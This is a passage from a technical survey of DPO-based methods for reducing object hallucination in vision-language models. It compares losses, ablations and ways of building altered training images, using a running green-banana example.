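A long description may contain one wrong phrase among many correct ones, and standard DPO does not identify it. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the response loss and the conditional loss and adds two finer comparisons of text. A segment-level loss gives extra weight to the phrases that differ between the two responses, such as "green banana" and "yellow banana", and divides by the weighted length so that longer responses do not score higher. A token-level term compares the two responses by how far the trained model's next-word distributions have moved from the frozen model's along each one.

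The training data were 5,000 examples in which people had corrected a model's mistakes. With LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rate of object errors on Object HalBench was 14.1% before training, 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Adding only the conditional loss to DPO gave 9.8%, and adding only the finer text losses gave 9.2%, so the parts worked much better together, as with mDPO. However, experts who compared CHiP with DPO on MMHalBench found no difference on 63.5% of the questions, so the improvement in ordinary answers is smaller than the drop in object errors.

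Random damage to a picture can miss the object that the response describes. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (MFPO; Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts keywords from the text, uses a segmentation model to find the matching regions of the picture, and adds noise only there. It also trains on easy examples before hard ones, sorted by the model's uncertainty. Its margin loss has the same purpose as mDPO's anchor. Without this loss, the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses fell together during training, which is direct evidence of the problem in outcome B.

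On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method had a hallucination rate of 13.4% on Object HalBench. Removing the margin loss raised the rate to 16.9%, and removing the image loss raised it to 21.9%. Keeping the image loss but adding noise to the entire picture gave 21.7%, hardly better than removing the loss, so on this measure the contrast helped only when the damage was more selective.

Jiang and colleagues also trained mDPO on MFPO's data and measured a rate of 29.3%. MFPO did better even without its image loss, so its advantage cannot come only from altering the images better. Some of it comes from the order of the training examples, since training on all of them at once gave a rate of 16.0%.

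**A target for the contrast.** Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, start by splitting the model's preference between two responses into a text part and an image part:

log p(y⁺ | e) − log p(y⁻ | e) = [ log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) ] + [ contrast of y⁺ − contrast of y⁻ ]

Here p(y) is the response's probability without the image, and each contrast compares the true image with no image. In the earlier example, "green" had a probability of 0.05 without the image and 0.90 with it, while "yellow" went from 0.80 to 0.04. The text part is −2.8 and the image part is +5.9, for a total of 3.1 in favor of "green". Ordinary DPO raises the total, and a model can do this by changing only the text part.

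They describe two ways a model can be insensitive to images. Across-image insensitivity means the model's preference for one response over the other hardly changes when the altered image replaces the true one. Within-image insensitivity means the true image raises the likelihood of both responses by about the same amount, so it does not help the model choose. If the altered image has almost no effect on either response, the first kind implies the second.

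PEA-DPO trains with a response loss and an image loss, but no frozen reference model. Each loss falls to zero once the gap in average log-likelihood per token reaches a target. The image target is 4.5, which means the average token must be about 90 times more likely with the full image than with 9% of it masked. Words like "the" hardly depend on the image, so the image loss probably stays above zero on almost every example.

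Feng and colleagues go too far in saying that this objective provably reduces both kinds of insensitivity because it widens both gaps. The response gap can still grow through the text part, and the image loss involves only the preferred response. A model could satisfy the image loss by making every response less likely whenever it detects a mask, without changing its preference between "green" and "yellow".

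The results are still strong, with the Object HalBench rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B falling from 53.6% to 4.3%. But most of the improvement seems to come from the response loss. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 7.8% to 2.5% without the image loss and to 1.9% with it. Feng and colleagues used 22,000 response pairs labeled by a larger model, and better response pairs may leave less for the image contrast to correct.

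The same construction can cover other inputs. *MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which addresses writing short image descriptions for blind users, also replaces the text of the accompanying social media post with text from another post. It uses seven losses to compare changes to the image, the post and the response, separately and in every combination.

### Whether the models just say less

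A model can avoid mentioning absent objects by mentioning fewer objects. AMBER's coverage score helps to check this, since a description that leaves out more of the picture scores lower:

| Method and model | Hallucination rate, before and after (%) | Coverage, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny-3B | 64.9 → 37.7 | 75.6 → 67.4 |
| mDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 → 24.5 | 51.8 → 52.4 |
| CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.6 → 24.5 | 61.0 → 57.8 |
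| CHiP, Muffin-13B | 32.1 → 17.6 | 48.3 → 45.3 |
| MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 → 22.5 | 51.0 → 55.7 |
| MFPO, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.2 → 18.7 | 61.7 → 58.8 |
| PEA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 → 10.3 | 51.0 → 46.7 |
| PEA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.4 → 12.8 | 51.0 → 50.0 |

Coverage fell in six of the eight cases. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, kept coverage at 61.0% on LLaVA-1.6-7B and reduced the hallucination rate to 38.9%.

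For Bunny, a rough calculation suggests that shorter lists of objects explain only a small part of the gain. Before training, 9.8% of the objects it mentioned on AMBER were absent. If errors are independent, a hallucination rate of 64.9% corresponds to about ten mentions per description. Coverage fell by 11% in relative terms, and the same relative cut in mentions would lower the rate only to about 61%. But the share of wrong mentions also halved, to 4.9%. Together, the two changes would give a rate of about 37%, close to the measured 37.7%.

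Bunny may have learned to leave out the objects it was least sure about, which would lower both coverage and the error rate per mention even if it recognized objects no better than before. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor compared with the reduction in hallucination, but a user who needs a complete inventory of a picture might prefer the original model.

The better evidence against this explanation comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B. mDPO cut its hallucination rate by ten points with almost no change in coverage, and with MFPO it made fewer errors while covering more of the picture. The model trained with PEA-DPO seems more cautious, and Feng and colleagues themselves attribute its lower coverage to a tendency to avoid uncertain claims. They also measured its recall on Object HalBench, which was 52.3%, compared with 54.5% and 43.3% for two competing methods, so very short answers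 are unlikely to explain its lead over those methods. However, they give no recall for the original model, so these figures do not show how much detail the training removed.

### Using the altered image to write the rejected response

*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) obtains rejected responses by adding noise to the image features and letting the model answer. In one example, as the noise increases, "bear" becomes less likely and words such as "person" and "man" become more likely. It also creates rejected responses by asking the language model to insert plausible errors into existing annotations of the images. The preferred response is the original annotation. Training then uses ordinary DPO with the true image as input.

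With the green banana, bootstrapped preference optimization makes "yellow" less likely when the model sees the full picture, whereas mDPO's conditional loss makes "green" less likely when the model sees only the table. Bootstrapped preference optimization trains directly on the kind of picture users normally supply, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on the image. mDPO's conditional loss rewards that dependence, but half of its training signal applies to damaged pictures, which users rarely supply, so it helps only if the effect carries over to normal ones.

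The two responses in a bootstrapped pair also differ in writing style, because the preferred responses come from datasets, with some written by GPT-4V, while the rejected ones come from the model being trained. To control for this, Pi and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with its own answers to undamaged images as the rejected responses. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, rose from 31.7 to 32.4 with these answers and to 34.3 with answers to damaged images. Both versions share the difference in style, so the extra 1.9 points are the best evidence that damaging the image helped.

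The full method scored 36.8, compared with 33.3 after supervised training on the preferred responses alone. It also reduced the Object HalBench rate from 45.9% to 31.9%. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses stayed roughly stable while that of the rejected ones fell, so DPO does not always cause the decline in preferred-response likelihood that the anchor is meant to prevent.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, combined the two kinds of signal in a method called POVID. First, they asked GPT-4V to insert errors into 17,000 correct answers and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. In a second stage, they added a response that the model produces from a noisy image during training. At each position, the program shows the model the preceding words of the correct answer and takes its most likely next word.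 After "a knife and", for example, the correct word might be "plate", but with noise the model may favor "fork". With y₁ for GPT-4V's version, y₂ for the model's own and e′ for the noisy image, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β₀ · g(y⁺ | e) − β₁ · g(y₁ | e) − β₂ · g(y₂ | e′) )

The program scores y₂ under the noisy image, so the last term changes both the response and the input. Where y₂ has the same word as the correct answer, the comparison resembles mDPO's input pair, but where the words differ, the loss penalizes the word that came from the model's prior.

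The errors from GPT-4V helped more than the noisy images. On a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 66.8% to 39.6% with GPT-4V's errors alone, to 50.4% with noisy images alone, and to 31.8% with both. The gain was much smaller on Object HalBench, where Wang and colleagues' comparison table lists a rate of 48.1% for POVID and 53.6% for the original LLaVA model.

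A response written without the evidence can also be right by luck. Asked about a brown bear with the picture hidden, a model will probably say "brown", and ordinary DPO would then train it to avoid a correct answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, addressed this with a loss that reacts less strongly to suspicious pairs:

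loss = (1 − σ(z)^r) / r

Here z is the usual DPO gap times β, and r lies between zero and one. As r approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary DPO. The gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude β · σ(z)^r · (1 − σ(z)). If the model strongly favors the supposedly wrong response, so that σ(z) is 0.1, this magnitude is 0.9β under DPO but 0.09β with r = 1. The method sets r for each batch and makes it larger when the average gap is small. However, a model may also strongly favor a response because its prior is strong and wrong, and the loss then weakens the correction where it is most needed.

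Zhang and colleagues generated one set of rejected responses with the image hidden and another with the question hidden. The second set tends to contain irrelevant details from the picture. They added both sets to an existing preference dataset and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 32.0% for DPO on the original dataset, 29.0% for DPO with the new responses, and 25.7% with the modified loss. mDPO on the original dataset reached 35.3%. AMBER coverage rose from 51.0% before training to 54.1%, so describing less of the image does not explain the lower hallucination rate.

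Hiding the question reduced invented objects slightly more than hiding the image, with rates of 26.3% and 28.0% when only one new set was used at a time. Hiding the image worked better on a test of reliance on language priors, scoring 36.4 compared with 31.4 for hiding the question. Using both sets raised that score to 44.0, compared with 25.4 for DPO on the original data.

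## Pairing two inputs with two correct answers

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, argued that mDPO's conditional loss is unsound because it leaves out the normalizing term. Their alternative uses symmetric pairs, in which two similar inputs each have a correct response that is wrong for the other input. For example, one input might be a photo of a green banana with the answer "green", and the other a photo of a yellow banana with the answer "yellow".

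### The term that does not cancel

DPO starts from a reward r(x, y), which measures how good a response y is for an input x. The goal is to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to the frozen reference model p₀, and β sets the penalty for moving away. The best model for this goal is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so it is the sum of p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum for open-ended text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

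r(x, y) = β · g(y | x) + β · log Z(x)

DPO then assumes that people prefer one response to another with a probability of σ(difference in rewards). If both responses answer the same input, β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. But if one response y is scored under a true image e and an altered image e′, the difference is

r(e, y) − r(e′, y) = β · g(y | e) − β · g(y | e′) + β · log[ Z(e) / Z(e′) ]

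mDPO's conditional loss omits the final term, the offset.

For example, suppose β is 1, the only possible answers are "green" and "yellow", and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. For the green banana, the frozen model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so Z is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1, or about 1.86. For the yellow banana, it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, so Z is 0.9 × 2.72 + 0.1 × 1, or about 2.55. The offset is log(1.86 / 2.55), or about −0.31. Z is larger for the yellow banana because the frozen model is already more likely to answer correctly there.

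Liu and colleagues also derived how the offset changes the weight on each example's gradient. If u is the rest of the reward difference and c is the offset, the weight is σ(−u − c) with the offset and σ(−u) without it. At the start of training u is zero, so in the banana example the weight would be 0.58 with the offset and 0.50 without it. Leaving out the offset never reverses the gradient for a single example, but it gives some image pairs too much weight and others too little. Liu and colleagues argue that this harms visual understanding, though the derivation doesn't show by how much.

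### A positive contrast with a wrong answer

The conditional loss also inherits a weakness of the input contrast, which can be positive for the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Green banana | Yellow banana |
|---|---|---|
| "green" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "yellow" | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Each answer is more likely with its own picture than with the other. The contrast is 2.71 for "green" and 0.46 for "yellow". But the model still answers "yellow" when given the picture of the green banana.

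Reading down a column reveals the error. The within-image gap is the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer for the same picture. It is log(0.30 / 0.60), or −0.69, for the green banana and log(0.95 / 0.02), or 3.86, for the yellow one. The conditional loss never computes this gap, which is why Liu and colleagues call its supervision indirect. mDPO adds an ordinary response pair, but the rejected response may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the difference between the pictures.

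### S-VCO: each response across both images

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) began *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* by measuring the probability a vision-language model assigned to captions when given different pictures or none. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures that differ in some detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. On average, the captions were most likely with no picture and least likely with the matching picture. The style of the captions might explain part of this, since a model may favor longer text when it has a picture to describe. But that would not explain why the captions were less likely with the matching picture than with the contradicting one.

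Their method, S-VCO, takes each response through three inputs: the matching image e, no image, and the contradicting image e′. With g(y) for the change in log-likelihood without an image, the losses for the response y are

attend loss = −log σ( β · g(y | e) − β · g(y) )

reject loss = −log σ( β · g(y) − β · g(y | e′) )

The attend loss makes "green" more likely with the green banana than with no picture, and the reject loss makes it less likely with the yellow banana than with no picture. S-VCO then swaps the roles and applies both losses to "yellow", with the yellow banana as the matching image.

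Many altered images come from an image generator, so a model could lower a one-sided loss by making every response less likely whenever a picture looks generated. The swap blocks this shortcut because the generated picture in a symmetric pair is also the correct input for one of the responses, and making that response less likely would raise the loss on that half.

S-VCO improved LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's benchmark scores by an average of 8.6%. Without the swapped half, the improvement was 6.0%, and ordinary DPO on the same dataset gave 4.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on both correct image–response pairs lowered scores by 2.0%, so the gain did not come just from seeing more pictures. Wu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest average score on these same benchmarks for each model, which probably inflates all the results somewhat.

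S-VCO addresses the shortcut but neither of the problems above. All four of its losses compare different inputs, so each omits an offset, and none compares "green" with "yellow" for the same picture.

### SymMPO: both responses within each image

SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the same four combinations of image and response but groups them by image. With y as the correct response for e, and y′ as the correct response for e′, its pair loss is

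pair loss = −log σ( β · g(y | e) − β · g(y′ | e) ) − log σ( β · g(y′ | e′) − β · g(y | e′) )

Each logistic term involves only one image, so the normalizing terms cancel as in ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO can succeed without images, but the pair loss falls below its starting value only if the model responds differently to the two pictures. If training makes "green" more likely relative to "yellow" by the same amount for every picture, this helps with the green banana and hurts equally with the yellow one, so the pair loss cannot fall below its starting value of 2 · log 2, or about 1.39.

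SymMPO adds a margin-consistency loss, which penalizes a difference between the two gaps:

margin loss = ( [ g(y | e) − g(y′ | e) ] − [ g(y′ | e′) − g(y | e′) ] )²

Suppose the gaps are 30 for one image and 10 for the other. At the published settings, the weighted pair loss is 0.18 and the weighted margin loss is 0.04. If both gaps are 20, these fall to 0.13 and zero. The pair loss alone is lower when the gaps are balanced, because widening a gap reduces it less as the gap grows. The margin loss strengthens this effect.

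The stated reason for the margin loss is that nearly identical images should produce similar gaps. This is doubtful when the model already favors one answer. The gaps measure how much the model has changed since training began, and it may need to change a lot to say "green" but hardly at all to say "yellow".

The full method also includes ordinary DPO with a separate hallucinated response, and an anchor for each of the two correct responses. Removing parts from LLaVA-1.5-7B's training gave these hallucination rates:

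| Training | MMHalBench, % | Object HalBench, % of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full SymMPO | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| Without the pair loss | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| Without the margin loss | 54.2 | 21.1 |
| Without the anchors | 59.4 | 21.6 |

The pair loss is the component that addresses the theoretical objection, but removing it hurt results on MMHalBench less than removing any other component and slightly improved them on Object HalBench. MMHalBench is small, so the ranking of the components by importance is uncertain, but the table provides no evidence that the pair loss accounts for most of the benefit.

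SymMPO also needs a correct response for the altered image. Preparing one takes more work and is not always possible. When Liu and colleagues used black images, SymMPO did worse than mDPO, probably because there is nothing meaningful to say about a black image.

### IC-VCO: both images in one prompt

SymMPO never shows the model both pictures together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, do so in a method called IC-VCO. The prompt contains both images in random order, followed by the question and an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". With M for the two images together and q₁ for the question with an instruction to use the green banana, the loss is

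two-image loss = −log σ( β · g(y | M, q₁) − β · g(y′ | M, q₁) )

A mirrored loss uses the same images with an instruction to use the yellow banana, so "yellow" is the preferred response. Each loss compares two responses to the same images and instruction, so the normalizing terms cancel. The model can compare the pictures directly, and it cannot succeed by always giving the same answer, because the correct answer changes with the instruction.

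Users usually supply one image, so IC-VCO also applies DPO to each image separately. The two single-image losses for each pair add up to SymMPO's pair loss. IC-VCO adds the two-image comparison and a distillation loss that transfers the result of this comparison to the single-image case.

**Distillation.** The distillation loss works with two probabilities, each obtained by applying σ to a DPO gap. Let P be the probability that the correct response wins when the model sees both images, and S the same probability when it sees only one. The loss is

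distillation loss = −[ P · log S + (1 − P) · log(1 − S) ]

The loss is lowest when S equals P. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.6, the gradient raises S toward 0.8. Training treats P as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by making the two-image comparison less certain. The loss applies only if S is below P and P is above 0.5, meaning the two-image comparison favors the correct response. Without the first condition, the loss would lower S whenever the single-image comparison was already doing better.

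Deng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time from training on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B. The scores are averages across five benchmarks:

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 59.14 |
| Full IC-VCO | 63.35 |
| Without the conditions on distillation | 63.22 |
| Without treating P as a constant | 63.12 |
| Without focusing on the words that differ | 63.10 |
| Without distillation | 63.04 |
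| Without the single-image losses | 62.69 |
| Without the anchors | 61.15 |

The anchors matter by far the most, as removing them lowers the score by 2.20 points. The distillation loss adds 0.31 points and its safeguards add less, so these differences could easily be noise. More surprisingly, most of the gain remained without the single-image losses, when preference training used only two-image prompts. However, every version first went through supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses, so preference training does not account for the whole improvement over the original model.

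Late in training, the two-image comparison favored the correct response 8.4 percentage points more often when the relevant image came second. The difference was only 0.6 points for the single-image comparison, so little of this order bias carried over.

### The same four numbers, grouped differently

S-VCO and SymMPO are more closely related than their loss formulas suggest. Ignoring S-VCO's no-image step, which cancels in the sum, the two methods use the same four values of g. Added up over a symmetric pair, the across-image and within-image gaps have the same total:

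[ g(y | e) − g(y | e′) ] + [ g(y′ | e′) − g(y′ | e) ] = [ g(y | e) − g(y′ | e) ] + [ g(y′ | e′) − g(y | e′) ]

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four terms with the same signs. This also holds for plain log-likelihoods. In the banana table, the across-image gaps are 2.71 and 0.46, and the within-image gaps are −0.69 and 3.86. Both pairs add up to 3.17.

The normalizing terms also cancel in the across-image total. The offset for "green" is β · log[ Z(e) / Z(e′) ], and the offset for "yellow" is its negative, β · log[ Z(e′) / Z(e) ]. But a method that puts each gap into its own logistic loss applies σ to each gap separately, so the offsets do not cancel.

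The two halves of a symmetric method partly compensate for a missing offset. At the start of training, an offset of −0.31 would give the loss for "green" a push of 0.58 and the loss for "yellow" a push of 0.42. Without the offset, both are 0.50, so the total is 1 either way. Leaving out the offset therefore initially changes only how the training signal is divided between the two halves. One-sided methods such as mDPO have no other half to compensate.

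One could also put the total inside a single logistic loss. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses such a loss to train models to rely on a helpful caption that accompanies an image. It computes the gap between a correct and a hallucinated response with the caption, subtracts the gap without it, and applies the logistic loss to the difference. The normalizing terms cancel within each gap, even though the loss compares two inputs.

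The drawback is that the total can be large while one of the gaps has the wrong sign. The banana table has a total of 3.17 and a wrong answer for the green banana. A model can also increase the difference by weakening its preference for the correct response when the caption is missing. Ko and colleagues therefore apply ordinary DPO with and without the caption too. These are the hallucination rates on Object HalBench, as a percentage of responses:

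| Losses used | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with the caption | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Adding the difference loss | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Adding DPO without the caption as well | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The difference loss helped only when combined with DPO on both inputs. On a benchmark of 300 images, the final improvements amount to about three descriptions for each model.

### How much the offset matters

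The offset is hard to measure directly because computing Z would require the reward of every possible response. Deng and colleagues instead compared two ways of training on single images. The first compared the same response under two images and ignored the offset, while the second compared two responses under one image, where there is no offset. The first method scored 1.97 points lower than the second when an image generator made the altered pictures from scratch, and 0.56 points lower when they were careful edits of the originals.

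This fits the objection, since an edited picture resembles the original more closely and probably has a similar Z. But the control changed both what the loss compares and whether the normalizing terms cancel. Comparing two responses under one image trains the model on the choice it has to make at test time, so it might work better even if every offset were zero. The gap may also be smaller on edited pictures because a picture generated from scratch often differs from the original in style and background, so the model can easily tell the two images apart without checking the detail that matters.

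They also reintroduced the mismatch in the two-image setting by comparing the same response under the two instructions. Performance fell again, but by less. The offsets should be smaller here because only the instruction changes, but the comparison itself also changed, as before. A cleaner test would vary the offset while keeping the comparison fixed, perhaps in a toy task with few enough answers to compute Z exactly.

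Other results from Deng and colleagues suggest that the practical effect is small. They trained mDPO and a version of SymMPO on two models and two datasets. The overall scores differed by less than 0.2 points in all four comparisons, and each method scored higher in two. Both methods use within-image comparisons and anchors, but mDPO also includes the loss with the missing offset. If that loss did serious harm, mDPO should have scored clearly lower. S-VCO, in which every loss omits an offset, scored higher than SymMPO on one model and lower on the other.

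### A ranking loss does not need the derivation

The objection assumes that the conditional loss has to follow from DPO's theory of rewards. It can also be read as an ordinary ranking loss, which trains the model to give the true image a higher score than the altered one. The simplest version uses the plain input contrast:

σ( log p(y | e) − log p(y | e′) ) = p(y | e) / [ p(y | e) + p(y | e′) ]

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that someone wrote y about e, if e and e′ were equally likely beforehand. For "green" in the banana table, it is 0.30 / 0.32, or 94%. The formula has no unknown constant because the model's probabilities for each image add up to one. mDPO's loss also subtracts the frozen model's log-likelihoods and multiplies by β, so it doesn't give exactly this probability, but it still rewards the same ranking.

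*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the ranking to several images by training the model to rank the true image above three altered ones. It does not correct for the normalizing terms.

DPO's theory supports part of this reply. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to an input never changes which response people prefer for that input. In the banana example, adding 0.31 to both rewards for the green banana brings the offset to zero without changing which response people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that among rewards that differ only by such additions, exactly one equals β · g with no normalizing term. A developer can choose that reward, which removes the offset for every pair of images.

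This is a choice, however, and preferences between responses to the same image cannot confirm it, because they don't show whether a good answer to one image deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another. Applying DPO's formula across images therefore requires an added assumption about how those rewards compare. So does using the "correct" loss with the offset included, because the size of the offset depends on the same arbitrary choice.

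Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, defend a closely related loss differently. They treat the image, question and answer as a single item and assume people prefer the item with the undamaged image. From this they derive that their loss is an upper bound on the objective DPO is meant to optimize. But an upper bound can be far from the quantity it bounds, so lowering it doesn't guarantee much improvement in the original objective.

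The ranking interpretation removes the need for an offset, but it doesn't solve the green banana problem. The loss ranks images for a given response, while a user needs the model to rank responses for a given image. In PEA-DPO, ranking images helped on its own, but less than ranking responses. When Feng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with only the image loss, 4.2% of the objects it mentioned on AMBER were absent from the picture, compared with 2.5% with only the response loss.

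## Making the altered input

An input contrast trains a model to use whatever differs between the two inputs. For a question about the color of a banana, if the altered input is a black square, the model can widen the contrast just by detecting that there is a picture. If the altered input is a photograph of a street, the model only has to detect the general subject. For the color to matter, the altered picture has to show a similar banana in a different color. A hard negative is an altered input that differs from the true one only in the detail that decides the answer.

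An altered image can fail in two ways. It may have a giveaway, such as blur, that lets the model recognize the image as altered without checking the evidence. Or it may still support the response, which makes the training label wrong. For example, the loss would then make "The banana is green" less likely for a picture that still shows a green banana.

False labels also make a model more likely to learn giveaways such as blur. Suppose all the altered images are blurred, and 30% of them still show the green banana. A model can then identify the altered image by its blur in every pair, but by the missing banana in only 70% of pairs, so relying on blur gives a lower loss.

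### Blank and random images

A black image supports no claim about what it shows, so the label is rarely false. The exceptions are responses that don't depend on the image, such as "Bananas grow in bunches". But a black image is the easiest altered image for a model to recognize without checking the evidence.

A random photograph from the same dataset shows no damage, but its subject is usually different enough for the model to reject it easily. Short answers also produce false labels. For example, if the question is whether there is a person in the picture and the answer is "Yes", many random photographs support that answer.

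Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of altered image when they trained Bunny with mDPO. The last row comes from their test without the conditional loss:

| Altered image | Object HalBench, % of responses |
|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0 |
| Standard augmentations | 32.3 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7 |
| Random image | 40.7 |
| None | 40.3 |

On this benchmark, random images were no better than having no image contrast at all.

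### Noise, augmentations and crops

Noise keeps the image's layout but adds a grain that the model can detect. Its strength is hard to choose, because a green banana still looks green under light noise, while very heavy noise amounts to a blank image. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* reports that models tend to give the preferred answer even when the image is heavily distorted. The models may be answering from their prior, or the distorted image may still contain enough evidence.

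Adding noise only to the region that determines the answer makes a false label less likely, and in MFPO it worked much better than adding noise to the whole picture. Zhu and colleagues do the same for medical images in *MMedPO*, adding noise to the lesion. But a model can still tell that an image was altered from the noisy patch, as it can from the masks in PEA-DPO.

The standard augmentations in the table come from MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders. They include flips, blur, color changes and moderate crops. They were designed to change a picture's appearance while preserving its content, so they often leave the response true. For example, a green banana is still green when the picture is mirrored. Converting the picture to grayscale removes the evidence that the banana is green, but not the evidence that it lies on a table.

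A random crop may or may not remove the evidence. *DeiT III* (2022), a paper on training image classifiers, notes that the aggressive crops common in that field often leave out the labeled object. Such crops teach a classifier the wrong label, but mDPO needs the object to be missing. Enlarging a small crop to full size also makes it look coarse, which is another sign that the image was altered.

In Wang and colleagues' paper, "0–20%" could mean that the crop keeps up to a fifth of the picture or that it removes up to a fifth. Keeping seems more likely. If the crop removed at most a fifth, the remaining picture would usually still support the whole response, so most of the training labels would be false, and such labels seem unlikely to lower the hallucination rate by 13 points. If the crop keeps up to a fifth, the larger crops did worse because they left more of the response true.

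### Similar, regenerated and edited pictures

A similar photograph is a real picture, so it shows no damage. Liu and colleagues pair each image in the dataset with its nearest neighbor using CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors and places matching ones close together. How close the neighbor is depends on what the dataset contains, and two photographs usually differ in many ways.

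In one of their training pairs, the question is how the people in the photograph know each other. One photograph shows two men and a woman at a dining table, and the other shows two men, a woman and a child. The main answer, that they are probably relatives sharing a meal, fits both photographs. Only secondary details, such as the number of people, make each response wrong for the other photograph. A loss over the whole response therefore also penalizes many words that are true.

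An image generator can instead draw a new picture from a caption. Because a caption never specifies everything, the generator also changes the background, lighting and style, and the model can use any of these to tell the pictures apart. Liu and colleagues tested this with captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for the original images. If the caption wrongly calls the green banana yellow, the new picture shows a yellow banana and is a good altered input, but if the caption is right, it shows another green banana and the label is false.

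A local edit recolors the banana and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This comes closest to isolating the evidence, but editing can leave traces, and the label is wrong if the edit fails. Training on symmetric pairs removes the incentive to reject edited images in general. But if the edits follow a pattern, such as always making the more common answer true, a model could learn to give the common answer whenever it detects editing.

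### Why the comparisons disagree

Liu and colleagues compared black, cropped, noisy, regenerated and similar images in both SymMPO and mDPO. Crops and black images did worse than the other three kinds. Liu and colleagues suggest that crops may cut out objects the question asks about, and that the kinds that did better keep more of the original content. But Wang and colleagues got their best result from crops.

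Part of the conflict may come from the size of the crops. Liu and colleagues kept half the width and half the height, or 25% of the area. If the percentages in Wang and colleagues' test are the share kept, 25% falls in the 20–50% range, where crops did poorly in that test too. Wang and colleagues also didn't test similar or regenerated images, so their result shows only that small crops beat larger crops, standard augmentations and random images.

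The losses also differ in what they require of an altered image. A crop showing only a corner of the table is enough for mDPO, but SymMPO also requires a meaningful response to that crop. This difference can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that crops worked poorly in mDPO too.

The training data may matter too. On Liu and colleagues' data, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 12.9%, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the captions used to check the training responses, which often missed fine details. mDPO and SymMPO, which both include image comparisons, did better than DPO on most of the other benchmarks. Object HalBench, the only benchmark in the table above, may therefore be a poor guide to which altered images work best on this data.

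### Editing one detail

Deng and colleagues built their local edits from Liu and colleagues' dataset of about 21,400 examples. A vision-language model, QwenVL-Plus, first plans the edit from the image, the question, the correct response and a rejected response. If the rejected response contains a specific false detail, the planned edit makes that detail true. For example, if the rejected response says a green banana is yellow, the instruction would be to turn the banana yellow. If there is no suitable error, the planned edit contradicts a detail in the correct response instead. About 81% of the final pairs came from making a false detail true.

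An image editor then carries out the instruction. It works on square images, so the program pads each picture to a square and removes the padding afterward. This keeps the unedited parts aligned with the original and avoids distortions that could reveal which picture was edited.

QwenVL-Plus also rewrites the correct response to fit the edited picture, changing as few words as possible. For example, "A green banana lies on the table" becomes "A yellow banana lies on the table". The original rejected response would be a poor substitute because it may contain other errors. Keeping the rest of the sentence fixed prevents the model from choosing between the responses by length or style, and it lets the program record which words changed.

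Finally, QwenVL-Plus checks the picture against the instruction and the new response, and corrects small errors in the text. The program discards failed edits and pictures with unintended changes. This produced 19,453 pairs, a success rate of 91%. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 to the originals, compared with 72.88 for images generated from scratch. The same model plans and checks the edits, so it may miss some of its own mistakes.

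Deng and colleagues trained two models with each of six methods, once on regenerated pictures and once on edited ones. The edited data gave a higher overall score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.23 points, with a median gain of about 0.5. The edited data also came with the rewritten responses and a record of the changed words, which all the methods used, so the pictures may not account for the whole gain.

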